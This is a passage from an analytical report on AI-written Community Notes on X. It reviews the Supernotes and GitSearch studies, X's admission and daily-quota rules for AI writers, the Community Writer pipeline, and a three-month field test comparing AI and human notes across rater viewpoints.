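Later data from the platform suggest that getting raters' attention is the harder part. In Li and Bakker's live test, AI notes got better individual ratings than human notes from across the political spectrum, but fewer of them, and their helpfulness scores were about the same. Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts, have done much worse. De and colleagues found in a 2026 study that half of these notes had five or fewer raters, even when raters of all versions were counted together. The median was 12 for other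 AI notes and 23 for human notes. Over the same period, 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes.

The 1.8% shows that a good draft can achieve little without raters, but it isn't a forecast for Supernotes, because Collaborative Notes are a different system and tend to appear on posts that no one else has written about. De and colleagues found that the revisions made the notes significantly more helpful, but fewer than 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. The researchers suggest that a model like the one in the Supernotes system could help decide which suggestions to adopt. That would at least direct the available ratings to better versions.

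### What the jury adds

The main experiment can't show whether the jury was necessary. The Supernotes might have beaten the volunteers' notes because GPT-4o-mini merged those notes into clean prose, in which case a single draft would be enough. De and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, an ablation, which removes one part of a system to see what it contributed. For each of 40 randomly chosen posts, they compared the Supernote with a summary picked at random from the model's drafts. Twenty new participants, again half left-leaning and half right-leaning, each judged 20 posts, which gave 400 comparisons.

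The Supernote won 61.5% of these comparisons, with a confidence interval from 57% to 66%. Both texts came from the same model and the same prompt, so the difference must come from the scoring stage. That stage includes both the filters and the jury, but the filters reject so few drafts that the jury probably accounts for most of the difference.

De and colleagues also looked at where the advantage came from. When the two texts drew on different sets of existing notes, the Supernote won 62.4% of the time, which they take as evidence that the jury finds the better source material. When both texts drew on the same notes and only the writing could differ, the Supernote won 59.1% of the time. The interval for this figure runs from 50% to 68%, so the jury's ability to pick better wording is less certain than its overall benefit.

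No participant compared a random summary with a volunteer's note, so the two experiments don't directly show how much the drafting achieves without the jury, but they allow a rough estimate. The Supernote beat the volunteer's note at odds of about 3 to 1 and the random summary at about 1.6 to 1. If such odds multiply, as standard models of paired comparisons assume, a random summary would beat the volunteer's note at 3/1.6, or about 1.9 to 1. That is a win rate of roughly 65%, which the jury raises to 75%.

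By this estimate, somewhat more than half of the Supernotes' advantage came from having AI merge the notes, and the rest from choosing among the results. The estimate combines different participants and different numbers of posts, so it could easily be off by several points. It may also understate the jury's contribution, because De and colleagues had used the jury's scores to choose the prompt, so even the random summaries had benefited from predicted ratings.

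The gain from the jury is probably worth having for a developer, since extra drafts from a small model cost little. How large the gain would be with today's models is harder to say. A stronger language model might write first drafts so good that selecting among several adds less, but it might also produce better and more varied candidates for the jury to choose from.

### Searching for missing evidence

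A Supernote can't exist until volunteers have written something, and that limits the system most on new posts, where speed matters. GitSearch, which Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *GITSEARCH*, present as a way around this, looks for evidence on the web and treats any existing notes as clues to what is missing. It works in three phases:

1. A language model reads the post and any undecided notes, and lists the gaps in them. The list has six types of gap, such as a claim without evidence, a contradiction between notes or a vague reference. Each gap gets a severity from 1 to 5 and a suggested search query.
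2. A model with web access receives this list, searches for evidence on the gaps and writes a short fact-checking article.
3. A model without web access condenses the article into a note of at most 280 characters. The prompt tells it to use only claims and links from the article.

One post in the test was the single word "FIRED." Two volunteers had treated it as a false report about Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve. A third thought the author was only expressing a wish. GitSearch marked this contradiction as the most serious gap, and its search found that Donald Trump had said the same day that firing Powell was "highly unlikely". The evaluator preferred the resulting note to the human one and to those of two other AI systems. In a manual check of 100 cases, Singh and colleagues judged that about 85% of the gaps identified in the first phase were accurate.

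The GitSearch evaluation covered 488 posts about US politics from May to September 2025, each with a human note that had helpful status. Only 265 of the posts, or 54%, also had an undecided note that a summarising system could use. GitSearch produced notes for 99% of the posts.

One of its competitors, "Supernotes-Lite", gives a language model the existing notes and each note's share of helpful ratings, and asks for one combined note. It doesn't generate 100 candidates and has no simulated jury, so it is closer to the random summary in the ablation than to a real Supernote. Another competing model searched the web without a list of gaps. For the human evaluation, all three AI systems used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two evaluators with research experience and some knowledge of US politics each judged the notes on 50 posts.

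| | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Notes with all necessary context | GitSearch preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitSearch | 3.87 | 87% | – |
| Web search without gap list | 3.44 | 65% | 59% |
| Human note with helpful status | 3.36 | 69% | 69% |
| Supernotes-Lite | 3.14 | 53% | 81% |

Supernotes-Lite scored slightly below the human notes here, although the difference was not statistically significant. The AI notes clearly won in the Supernotes experiment, but the human notes there were still undecided. X's raters had already approved the human notes in the GitSearch test, so these were presumably harder to beat. The full Supernotes system also had a jury, which Supernotes-Lite lacked. The 81% therefore shows that fresh evidence beats a plain summary of existing notes, not that GitSearch beats Supernotes.

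The comparison with ordinary web search is the cleanest of the three, because both systems used the same model and had one search call each. GitSearch also made additional calls before and after the search, so some of its advantage may come from extra processing. Its notes were about 37 characters longer than the human ones on average, but length is a less likely explanation because the advantage remained after Singh and colleagues controlled for it.

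However, the human evidence is limited. Each evaluator judged a different set of 50 posts, so only one person judged each note, compared with about five in the Supernotes experiment. Singh and colleagues did not select evaluators to represent opposing viewpoints and did not calculate helpfulness scores, so the test can't show whether GitSearch's notes would appeal to both sides.

GitSearch also had the benefit of hindsight, because it searched after reporters had sorted out many of the stories, while human writers had only what was known at the time. Singh and colleagues found signs that this helped the system. An AI judge rated the helpfulness of its notes at 3.51 for posts from May, and between 2.98 and 3.16 for posts from June to August. The trend was uneven, but they concede that GitSearch may be less reliable on breaking news than its averages suggest.

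The AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored notes on the full test set, far more than two people could read. On 300 notes that both the judge and a person had rated, their helpfulness scores had a rank correlation of 0.449, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement in ranking, was 0.376, which means the judge and the human put a pair of notes in the same order about 69% of the time, leaving ties aside, compared with 50% by chance.

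This modest agreement affected the results. On posts where both systems could produce a note, the GPT-5.2 judge rated GitSearch only 0.09 points above Supernotes-Lite, while human evaluators rated it 0.73 points higher. A developer who had used the judge to choose between the systems would have found them nearly equal. Singh and colleagues suspect that the judge undervalued notes that made the same point with different words and sources, because it compared every note with the human-written one. They rely on the human ratings for their main conclusions. The simulated jury in the Supernotes system was trained on real votes and didn't need a human-written note for comparison, so it doesn't share this particular flaw.

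GitSearch can produce a wrong note that looks good. The writer of one post asked whether "Tucker", meaning the commentator Tucker Carlson, had said that "this doesn't exist", without explaining what "this" was. GitSearch's first phase flagged the vague reference in the existing notes as a top-priority gap. The system then searched as if the post were about *moharebeh*, an offence under Iranian law, and produced a note saying that Carlson had never denied its existence. The note had a calm tone and three links, so filters for opinion and broken links would probably have let it through, even though nobody had asked about *moharebeh*.

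## X's rules for AI note writers and the systems built on them

Supernotes and GitSearch chose their own posts and recruited their own judges, but an AI note writer on X can't do either. X decides which posts it may write about and how many notes it may submit each day, and both depend on how raters received its earlier notes.

X announced its AI note writer programme on 1 July 2025, in a post quoted by PC Gamer's *X's latest terrible idea allows AI chatbots to propose Community Notes* (2025). From that day, anyone could build an AI writer that might "earn the ability to propose" notes. Miller and colleagues date the first admission of an AI writer to 2 September 2025. Nathanpmyoung, an independent developer who built an early bot, says in *World's First AI Community Note* that it wrote the first AI note raters approved.

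That bot used a Perplexity search model to find and summarise articles about the post, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write a note. Further calls to Claude checked that the linked page supported the note and removed weak drafts. The bot's worst recurring error was to declare that something hadn't happened on the basis of only a handful of search results, so the developer told it to report what a source says and leave the verdict to readers. When rumours of Donald Trump's death spread in August 2025, the preferred note said only that he had been seen golfing on 29 August, and gave a link.

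### Admission

This section describes the rules as of June 2026. An AI note writer needs its own X account, with a verified email address and phone number, and the account can't already belong to a Community Notes contributor. The AI note writer can use X's interface to request posts, test drafts, submit and delete notes, and read statuses and ratings. It can't rate notes. Purple text on the rating form marks its notes as AI-generated.

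A new account starts with an entrance test called "earn-in". It submits practice notes, which raters never see, and software checks the latest 50:

- At least 95% must have links that open, which in practice means 48 of the 50.
- At least 98%, or 49 notes, must get past a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
- The notes must score well enough on ClaimOpinion, a small language model that predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.

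X trained ClaimOpinion on past notes, their statuses and the reasons raters had ticked. X compares the model's scores for the new account's notes with its scores for notes that reached helpful status. At least 15 of the account's 50 notes must score above the 20th percentile of those helpful notes, and no more than 15 may score below the 5th percentile. An account could pass with 15 notes that score like helpful ones, 20 borderline notes and 15 that score worse than nearly all the notes raters have approved.

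Only five of the 65 accounts that began earn-in failed, all on ClaimOpinion. Another 13 never submitted the required 50 notes, and the remaining 47 passed. Of those 47, 15 never published a note for raters, and 19 of the other 32 were still active.

The test keeps out broken and abusive bots, but it doesn't check whether a note is true or whether the linked page supports it. Developers can also run ClaimOpinion on their drafts first, and rewrite or discard those with low scores. A writer can therefore pass by learning what scores well, and its notes aren't really judged until volunteers start rating them.

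### Which posts an AI may write about

Human writers can propose a note on any post, but AI writers have to choose from four feeds, which X fills according to how strongly users have signalled that a post may mislead. Users can signal this explicitly by requesting a note, or implicitly, for example by replying to ask Grok whether the post is true. X also considers how often a user's earlier requests led to helpful notes.

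| Feed | Signal from users | Posts per day | Median age of posts | Record required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests | 428 | 10.1 hours | None beyond earn-in |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 100 notes written, hit rate of at least 5%, at most 10% of notes with not-helpful status |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | As for Large |
| XXL | One implicit signal | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | As for Large, plus 100 more helpful than not-helpful notes in 90 days |

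A post usually enters the XXL feed first and moves into the smaller feeds as signals accumulate. The Small feed therefore has the posts that most clearly need a note, but gets them late. Even a new writer that drafts a note in one minute is typically working on posts that are ten hours old. Writers with access to the XXL feed see half of its posts within about three hours and a tenth within nine minutes.

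A writer's speed therefore depends partly on its past success, and a newcomer has to build its record on old posts. This seems a reasonable way to protect raters from untested bots, but it makes catching up harder for a new writer, because established ones may have had a note under the same post for hours.

Miller and colleagues checked how many of the posts with a helpful note by a human writer had appeared in each feed. The Small feed had included 24% of these posts, and the largest feed, XXL, had included 73%. More than a quarter of the posts were therefore never available for AI writers to propose notes on.

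### How many notes it may write

X sets each AI writer's daily limit mainly by its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

X calculates the rate over the last 14 days and over the last 100 notes, and uses the higher result. The 14-day calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that posts few people saw don't count against writers.

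Suppose X counts 200 of a writer's notes. If 26 have helpful status and 6 have not-helpful status, the hit rate is (26 − 6)/200, or 10%, and the writer may submit 50 notes a day. If 46 have helpful status and 6 have not-helpful status, the hit rate is (46 − 6)/200, or 20%, and the limit rises to 500 notes a day.

| Hit rate | Notes per day | Helpful minus not-helpful notes per day, if the rate holds |
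|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 100 |

The increase is gradual because the limit can't exceed five times the writer's average daily output over the past 30 days. A writer that has averaged 50 notes a day would first go up to 250 a day. New writers get 10 a day until they have submitted 20 notes. The limit drops to 5 a day if three of a writer's last five decided notes have not-helpful status, and to 2 if eight of the last ten do.

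X holds AI writers to a much higher standard than human ones. Among human notes that have a status or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are rated helpful and 9.0% not helpful, which gives a hit rate (helpful minus not helpful) of 1.4%. Under the formula, an AI account with that record would be allowed about four notes a day, which X raises to its usual minimum of five.

### What the limit rewards

An extra note raises a writer's hit rate only if its chance of helpful status, minus its chance of not-helpful status, is greater than the current rate. Writers with better records therefore have more reason to avoid contentious subjects. An accurate note on election fraud, for example, might have a 12% chance of helpful status and a 4% chance of not-helpful status, a difference of 8 points. That note is worth submitting for a writer with a 5% hit rate, but it would lower a 15% hit rate and, with it,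 the writer's limit for the next day.

A rate above 20% doesn't raise a writer's limit, because no writer can get more than 500 notes a day. A writer with a 25% rate on 200 notes could add 50 that all stay undecided and still have a rate of 20%. Highly successful writers can therefore write some difficult notes without lowering their limit, but the formula doesn't reward them for it.

The exception for notes with few ratings only partly protects writers of accurate notes. It removes a note from the 14-day calculation if hardly anyone rates it. But if dozens of people rate a note and split along political lines, the note stays undecided and counts in full. An accurate note can therefore count against its writer because the post it addresses divides people.

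Agents of Influence describes the effect from the builder's perspective. When the election bot expanded into health, it succeeded only on harmless questions. Notes saying that studies show COVID vaccines are safe, or that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer, got a very hostile reception. Raters also often rejected notes that went beyond the specific claim. For example, the builder had hoped to respond to a single case of non-citizen voting with research on how rare such cases are.

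The incentive has some benefits. A writer that must earn its limit has good reason to check its links, leave out snide remarks and skip posts that need no note, which saves raters' time. But the formula doesn't account for how much harm a false post might do, so a correction about body odour counts the same as one about polling hours.

### Changes since June 2026

Miller and colleagues paused updates to the feeds and to their own writer from 2 to 29 June 2026 to measure a stable system. Their paper, published in September, reports no later change to the rules but announces plans for a forum where researchers can compare AI writing methods directly. As the November midterms approached, Agents of Influence still described a limit tied to helpful status.

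X's documentation does little to clarify the current rules. In autumn 2026, X still instructed developers in its quickstart guide to submit every note in test mode, where the public can't see it. That can't be the rule for writers whose notes already appear under posts. On an overview page, X calls the interface a pilot and allows 250 submission requests a day, half the maximum in the quota formula. Either page may be out of date.

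### A post's path through the Community Writer

The largest AI note writer is the Community Writer, run by X's Community Notes team, which is part of SpaceXAI. It wrote about half of the notes that gained helpful status in June 2026. Its code is open source. According to Miller and colleagues, it runs outside the company's internal systems, uses only the public interface and has to meet the same entry and quota rules as everyone else.

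Suppose a post presents a photograph of an old flood as if taken today, and a user replies asking Grok whether it's real. That question can be enough to put the post in the XXL feed.

**Choosing the post.** A small neural network called the Notable Post Model estimates whether the post will ever have a helpful note from any writer. It uses the post's text, the author's followers and record of past notes, and how quickly people are viewing and sharing the post. The Community Writer works on the smallest feeds and most promising posts first, and takes the newest post in each queue.

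The model filters mostly on the XXL feed, where it passed only 17% of posts in June. It also wrongly dropped roughly a quarter of the XXL posts on which a human writer earned helpful status. The Community Writer can still consider a dropped post if more users ask for a note, because it doesn't apply this filter to the Small feed.

Two models research the post independently before drafting notes. One is Grok 4.20, with a long prompt about what makes a good note. The other is CN Grok, a version that SpaceXAI trained further on Community Notes data, which needs only a short prompt. Both can search the web and X, open links, and look at images and video. CN Grok also receives the sources that users suggested most often in their requests. Either model may decline to write a note if the post seems accurate or there is too little evidence. Otherwise, each produces up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion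 picks the best one from each model.

**Filtering.** The surviving drafts go through three filters, which the team calls rejectors:

- The Helpfulness Rejector is another specially trained version of Grok. It predicts whether raters will approve the note, and its threshold is lower when many users have asked for one.
- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the Community Writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures, to catch repeated mistakes.
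- The Screenshot Rejector checks posts with images or video against screenshots of the note's sources. For the flood photograph, the source must show exactly the same picture in its original context.

If both drafts pass, the Community Writer submits the one by CN Grok. On a random 10% of posts it may submit the Grok 4.20 note as well.

After the Community Writer submits a note, it checks the note's ratings every 60 seconds. A Deletion Model withdraws the note if it seems unlikely to succeed. The writing models try to produce a better version if the note is still undecided after one hour, and again if it is still undecided after three. A fourth filter, the Revision Rejector, accepts a new version only if it adds something substantial or makes the note more concise or accurate. If the system first examined a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can also make a second attempt later, when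 users may have supplied more information.

The filters are strict. During the four weeks in June, 682,889 posts entered the XXL feed. The Notable Post Model passed 116,649 of them, and the writing models produced drafts for 76,787. Notes on only 8,981 posts reached the raters, and 946 of those posts got a note rated helpful.

### Where human ratings enter

Users' requests supply the posts, and volunteers' ratings shape almost everything that follows.

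| Part of the system | What it takes from raters | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Notable Post Model | Statuses of past notes | Training data |
| CN Grok | Data on which notes people found helpful | Training data |
| ClaimOpinion | Past statuses and ticked reasons | Training data for choosing among drafts |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Community Notes data | Training data for a filter |
| Recent Context Rejector | Outcomes of 200 recent notes | Examples in a filter's prompt |
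| Deletion Model | Past ratings, and new ones every minute | Training data and live signal |
| X's scoring algorithm | Ratings of the submitted note | Decision on whether everyone sees it |

CN Grok comes close to the reinforcement learning from community feedback that Li and colleagues proposed. Miller and colleagues describe CN Grok's training only in general terms, so it isn't clear whether the reward was a predicted helpfulness score.

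Using ratings this often should make the system good at predicting what raters will approve. But CN Grok, ClaimOpinion and the Helpfulness Rejector all learned from raters' judgements, so an error that raters share could enter CN Grok's drafts and get past the other two. The writing models research the facts, and the Helpfulness Rejector can search the web. However, the Screenshot Rejector is the only filter built mainly to compare a note with its sources, and it handles only posts with images or video. The early bot by nathanpmyoung was much cruder, but it checked the linked page for every note.

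### Deletion after three ratings

A note needs about ten ratings to reach helpful status, but the Deletion Model can withdraw a note after three or four if the model's confidence is very high. The confidence threshold is lower once a note has five ratings. The model uses counts of each type of rating, split into three groups of raters by viewpoint, along with the reasons the raters ticked.

The split matters because the first raters may not be typical. Suppose a simpler system deleted every note whose first three ratings were "not helpful". If 70% of all raters would approve a note and the first three were a random sample, the chance of losing it would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the first three all came from a camp where only 40% approve, the chance would be 0.6³, or about 22%. A model that takes the three raters' viewpoints into account may be able to detect one-sided rejection and keep the note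 up for more ratings. It is harder to establish how often the actual model deletes notes that would have recovered, because deleted notes receive no more ratings.

Early deletion also improves the Community Writer's hit rate. A deleted note still counts in the total, but X doesn't subtract it from the number of helpful notes if the writer deletes it before raters give it not-helpful status. For example, a writer might have 200 notes, of which 46 are helpful and 16 are heading for not-helpful status. If the writer deletes none, the hit rate is 30/200, or 15%, and the limit is 200 notes a day. If the writer deletes ten of the 16 in time, the rate rises to 40/200, or 20%, and the limit to 500.

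This incentive is mostly sensible, since it spares raters from spending more time on a bad note. But it complicates the claim that humans decide. No AI writer can make a note visible without raters' approval, but software can end the vote by deleting a note after three people have rated it. Human writers may delete their notes too, though few would check the ratings every minute.

Outside developers can build the same kind of system only after their writers qualify for live ratings. X gives these to writers with at least 100 more helpful notes than not-helpful ones over 90 days, which is also the condition for the XXL feed.

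Each account has to earn a higher daily limit, up to 500 notes, but one operator can exceed that maximum by using several accounts. Across all feeds, retries and revisions, the Community Writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts in 28 days, or roughly 1,430 a day. Miller and colleagues say that it uses several accounts, partly to test new features without disturbing the main system. If the limit applies to each account separately, as the formula implies, it needed at least three. X's quickstart guide also allows an account only one note per post, so the extra Grok 4.20 notes presumably come from a second account.

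### Collaborative Notes

The Community Writer learns from raters mainly through their votes and the reasons they tick. With Collaborative Notes, which X began testing in February 2026, raters can also suggest changes to Grok's draft. Grok writes the draft when a contributor requests a note, and the system considers a new version as ratings and suggestions come in. *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026) reports that contributors whose suggestions lead to an update get a notification and can check whether X adopted their idea and why.

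At first, only contributors with "top writer" status could request such a note, and only on posts in English. That status requires a lifetime hit rate of at least 4% and at least ten more notes rated helpful than not helpful. In June 2026, 3.5% of active human writers had it. X has since opened requests to contributors whose Writing Impact, a score based on how raters judged the notes they wrote, is 5 or more. Anyone who can write notes and whose Writing Impact isn't negative can suggest changes.

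Raters still determine whether a Collaborative Note becomes visible, but they don't choose between its versions. According to X's announcement, quoted in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), the system "decides whether the new version is a meaningful improvement". X's bridging method applies only to the finished note.

Leaving this step to software makes sense because a vote on every edit would use up scarce ratings and slow down a format whose appeal is that notes can improve within minutes. But it gives Grok more influence than an ordinary AI writer, because Grok interprets what raters asked for as well as proposing text for them to accept or reject. An explanation of why Grok rejected a suggestion makes this influence easier to monitor, but contributors can't overrule the rejection.

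X is also interested in the suggestions as training material. Keith Coleman told Engadget that the format was a new way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback". A suggestion such as "this source is about a different year" contains far more information than a "not helpful" vote. Coleman said X might extend the feedback loop to outside AI writers if it worked well. In June 2026 Collaborative Notes were still a pilot, and Miller and colleagues left them out of their measurements.

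### Who may train on the ratings

Li and colleagues argued that open competition would limit the power of any one AI writer. The interface is open, but X's terms appear to rule out one of the main methods its own team uses.

On 4 June 2025, four weeks before it announced the AI programme, X changed its developer rules to ban the use of its interface or content to train or fine-tune a "foundation or frontier model" (Vidonne, 2025, *X ban using its content or API*). These terms refer to the large general-purpose models that chatbots run on. Vidonne suspects that X wanted to keep the value of its data for its own models, or to sell access. Miller and colleagues also mention the ban in a footnote.

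On a plain reading, the ban covers Community Notes ratings. X's developer agreement defines content to include posts, profiles and any other data that X makes available through its interface "or by any other means authorized by X". The definition doesn't mention ratings by name, but X publishes them for download, which looks like an authorised means. X could still grant exceptions or publish the ratings under separate terms.

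On that reading, an outside developer couldn't train an existing large language model on the public ratings to write better notes. SpaceXAI did this with CN Grok and did something similar for the Helpfulness Rejector. Companies and researchers elsewhere have capable models they could adapt and can download the ratings, so the obstacle is mainly legal.

The rest of the Community Writer is easier to copy. SpaceXAI has released the prompts for its writing models and filters, and the training code for the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model. The ban probably doesn't cover these two models, because they are small, specialised predictors. It is less clear whether the ban covers ClaimOpinion, whose training code X has also published. ClaimOpinion started from a general language model, and a strict reader might call that fine-tuning a foundation model, though X presumably doesn't intend its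 own published code to break its rules.

Developers can also put past notes and their outcomes into a model's prompt, as the Recent Context Rejector does, because this involves no training. They can learn a good deal that way, but a prompt holds a few hundred examples, while the public record contains millions of ratings. Newcomers face another obstacle because the Notable Post Model learned from posts that the Community Writer recorded from the feeds, and a writer limited to the Small feed can't collect the same data from the XXL feed.

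Grok can search all public posts on X for the Community Writer, while Agents of Influence's builder would have to pay for access to posts or for Grok, which adds to the gap between the two systems. Access to posts matters for election rumours because officials often respond on social media before they update a website, and many government sites block bots. The developer of the early bot doubts the bot would have existed without grants.

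Miller and colleagues are therefore right that the Community Writer follows the same entry and quota rules as its rivals, but developers don't all have the same options for building their models. The effect of the special training is still unknown. The system may submit notes from both CN Grok and Grok 4.20 on a random 10% of posts, which would allow a fairly clean comparison, but the paper reports results only for the Community Writer as a whole.

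## A three-month field test of one AI writer

The most detailed evidence on how X's raters judge AI notes comes from Li and Bakker, two MIT researchers who ran their own AI note writer on the platform from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with the 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

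### How the writer works

The writer is simpler than X's Community Writer. It uses two general-purpose models and produces one draft per post, with no simulated jury to choose among alternatives.

1. Software collects the post's text and date, its images or video thumbnails, and any post it quotes or replies to.
2. Grok 4 Fast reads the replies, checks whether the author runs a parody account and summarises how readers seem to understand the post. It then searches the web and X for evidence, with instructions to cover outlets on the left, in the centre and on the right.
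3. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decides whether to write a note. It can also answer that the post needs no note or that there isn't enough evidence, and the prompt tells it to decline when in doubt.
4. If the answer is yes, GPT-5-mini writes a note of under 280 characters that cites at least one of Grok's sources. The prompt asks for a note that people with different viewpoints would find helpful.
5. Software checks the links and the length, and runs X's ClaimOpinion model on the draft.

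The AI writer doesn't receive notes that other people have proposed, whereas a Supernote is made almost entirely from them. This matters for the comparison because human notes often came first, and the writer could otherwise have borrowed from them. It may still have received some of the same points through the replies that Grok reads.

The AI writer received user-flagged posts through X's feeds and skipped those it classified as too hard to handle, so the posts it wrote about were not a random sample. Human notes later earned helpful status on 7.8% of the posts it had classified as needing no note, and on 12.2% of those where it had found too little evidence. In the second group, people later wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts and 73% of the posts about AI-generated content, so the evidence often existed. The study therefore compares human and AI notes only on posts where the writer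 had fairly high confidence, which probably favours the AI.

### Late notes and missing ratings

On X's own measure of success, the human notes did better.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful status | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Not-helpful status | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Ratings per note (median) | 22 | 51 |
| Hours until helpful status (median) | 7.4 | 5.9 |

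These figures reflect when the notes arrived as well as how good they were. People can write a note as soon as they see a post, but an AI writer has to wait until enough users have flagged it. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Raters have more time to find an early note, and X also places it higher on the page. The AI notes received less than half as many ratings as the human notes, and the scoring algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

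About 30% of the AI notes got fewer than ten ratings, compared with 14% of the human notes. A note effectively needs ten ratings to reach helpful status, so these notes had little chance of reaching it. Li and Bakker therefore repeated the comparison, first with only notes that met minimum numbers of ratings, and then with only notes that a person and the AI had written on the same post within an hour of each other.

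| Notes compared | AI notes with helpful status | Human notes with helpful status |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| At least 50 ratings | 29.4% | 28.8% |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

Excluding notes with fewer than ten ratings removes more than half of the gap, and excluding those with fewer than 30 removes all of it. But this filter is awkward because the number of ratings a note gets depends partly on its success. Once a note has helpful status, everyone can see it, so it presumably collects more ratings. The filter then keeps the successful notes from both groups and drops many of the unsuccessful ones, and it drops more AI notes than human ones.

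Matching by time avoids this problem. The matched AI notes had a median of 54 ratings and the human notes 57, and the two groups reached helpful status about equally often. But only 190 AI notes had a match, so the true difference could be anywhere from 7 points in the AI's favour to 9 points against it.

Lateness therefore probably explains most of the AI's deficit. The AI was about as good as people at getting notes shown, though in none of these comparisons did its notes reach helpful status clearly more often than human notes. It was considerably better at avoiding rejection, and this difference was much more consistent. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 0.6% of the AI notes had not-helpful status, compared with 4.6% of the human notes, and the gap was about as wide at the other thresholds.

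The delay came from X's rules and isn't inherent to AI writing. By June 2026 the Community Writer, which can work from the largest and fastest feed, was usually the first to propose a note. Miller and colleagues found that it was first on 60% of the posts where both it and another writer had proposed one, excluding notes it had deleted.

### The advantage by viewpoint

Li and Bakker based their main analysis on individual ratings instead of statuses to avoid the problem of timing. A rating records one person's opinion of a note, regardless of how many others rated it.

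They coded the ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, as X does, and fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the rater factor f and from whether AI wrote the note. The model also allows for raters who are more lenient than others and for notes that are better or worse than average. Its estimates are

rating of a human note = 0.785 − 0.015f − 0.175f²

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The value of f is negative for left-leaning raters and positive for right-leaning ones. The f term allows the advantage to differ between left- and right-leaning raters, and the f² term allows it to shrink or grow towards both extremes.

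For a rater in the centre, f is zero and the advantage is 0.104, which Li and Bakker describe as roughly a ten-point increase in the chance of a "helpful" rating. For a left-leaning rater at −0.5, the advantage is 0.104 + 0.0435 − 0.0475 = 0.100. For a right-leaning rater at +0.5, it is 0.104 − 0.0435 − 0.0475 = 0.013.

| Rater factor | Human note | AI note | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.749 | 0.849 | 0.100 |
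| 0 | 0.785 | 0.889 | 0.104 |
| +0.5 | 0.734 | 0.747 | 0.013 |

The advantage is thus about as large on the moderate left as in the centre, but almost absent at the same distance to the right. According to the equation, it reaches zero at about +0.55 on the right and −1.0 on the left, and raters beyond these points would prefer the human notes.

Li and Bakker also fitted three other versions of the model. In two of them, the advantage at +0.5 is slightly negative (−0.02 and −0.03). The third sorts raters into groups instead of using the exact factor, and the advantage among right-leaning raters is 0.012.

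This is hard to reconcile with the first version of the paper, which reported "uniformly more positive evaluations" from across the political spectrum. The study's listing at the machine learning conference ICML, under the title *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?*, also describes the advantage as holding across raters of different political leanings. The claim fits better with simple averages, which the researchers based on the share of helpful ratings each note got from each group.

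| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful | AI advantage in the model with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (f below −0.15) | 79.6% | 68.1% | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 0.098 |
| Right (f above 0.15) | 73.1% | 67.5% | 0.012 |

The averages and the model give roughly similar results for left-leaning and neutral raters, but for right-leaning raters the averages show an advantage of almost six points for AI notes, while the model shows about one. The averages give a note with three ratings from the right the same weight as one with 200, and they don't correct for who did the rating. If the right-leaning people who rate AI notes are lenient, the average will make those notes look better than they are. The model adjusts for each rater's leniency, so it is the better guide to how the same person would rate the two kinds of note.

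The safest reading is that left-leaning and neutral raters preferred the AI notes and right-leaning raters were close to indifferent. This is still a good result for a system that rewards agreement, since the AI notes gained on one side without losing much on the other. But their advantage under X's scoring is smaller than the headline figure of 0.104 suggests. X's rating model has no f² term, so it fits a straight line through the ratings. Suppose that half of a note's raters are at −0.5 and half at +0.5. The line then runs from an advantage of 0.100 on the left to 0.013 on the right, and its height is about 0.057 in the middle, where X reads off the helpfulness score. The AI note gains roughly half of what it would with only centrist raters, even before the penalty for few ratings. With raters at −0.74 and +0.74, the gain would be zero.

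### The same raters on the same posts

People who rate AI notes may differ from people who rate human ones in ways that the model does not account for. Li and Bakker therefore also recalculated the helpfulness scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. These raters were similar to the rest in leniency and political leaning, although people who read every note under a post may well be more thorough than average.

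On these ratings, the AI notes had an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the human notes. After the researchers adjusted for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, which was statistically significant but small next to the 0.40 a note needs for helpful status. A gap that size could only change the outcome for notes that were already close to the threshold. The two groups did not differ significantly in status. Helpful status went to 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes, and not-helpful status to 0.9% and 1.4%. Both helpful shares are low because so few ratings per note remained.

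A still more direct comparison looks at people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. Li and Bakker found 21,978 such comparisons by 10,345 raters. The rater gave both notes the same rating in 71% of them, and rated the AI note higher in 54.4% of the rest.

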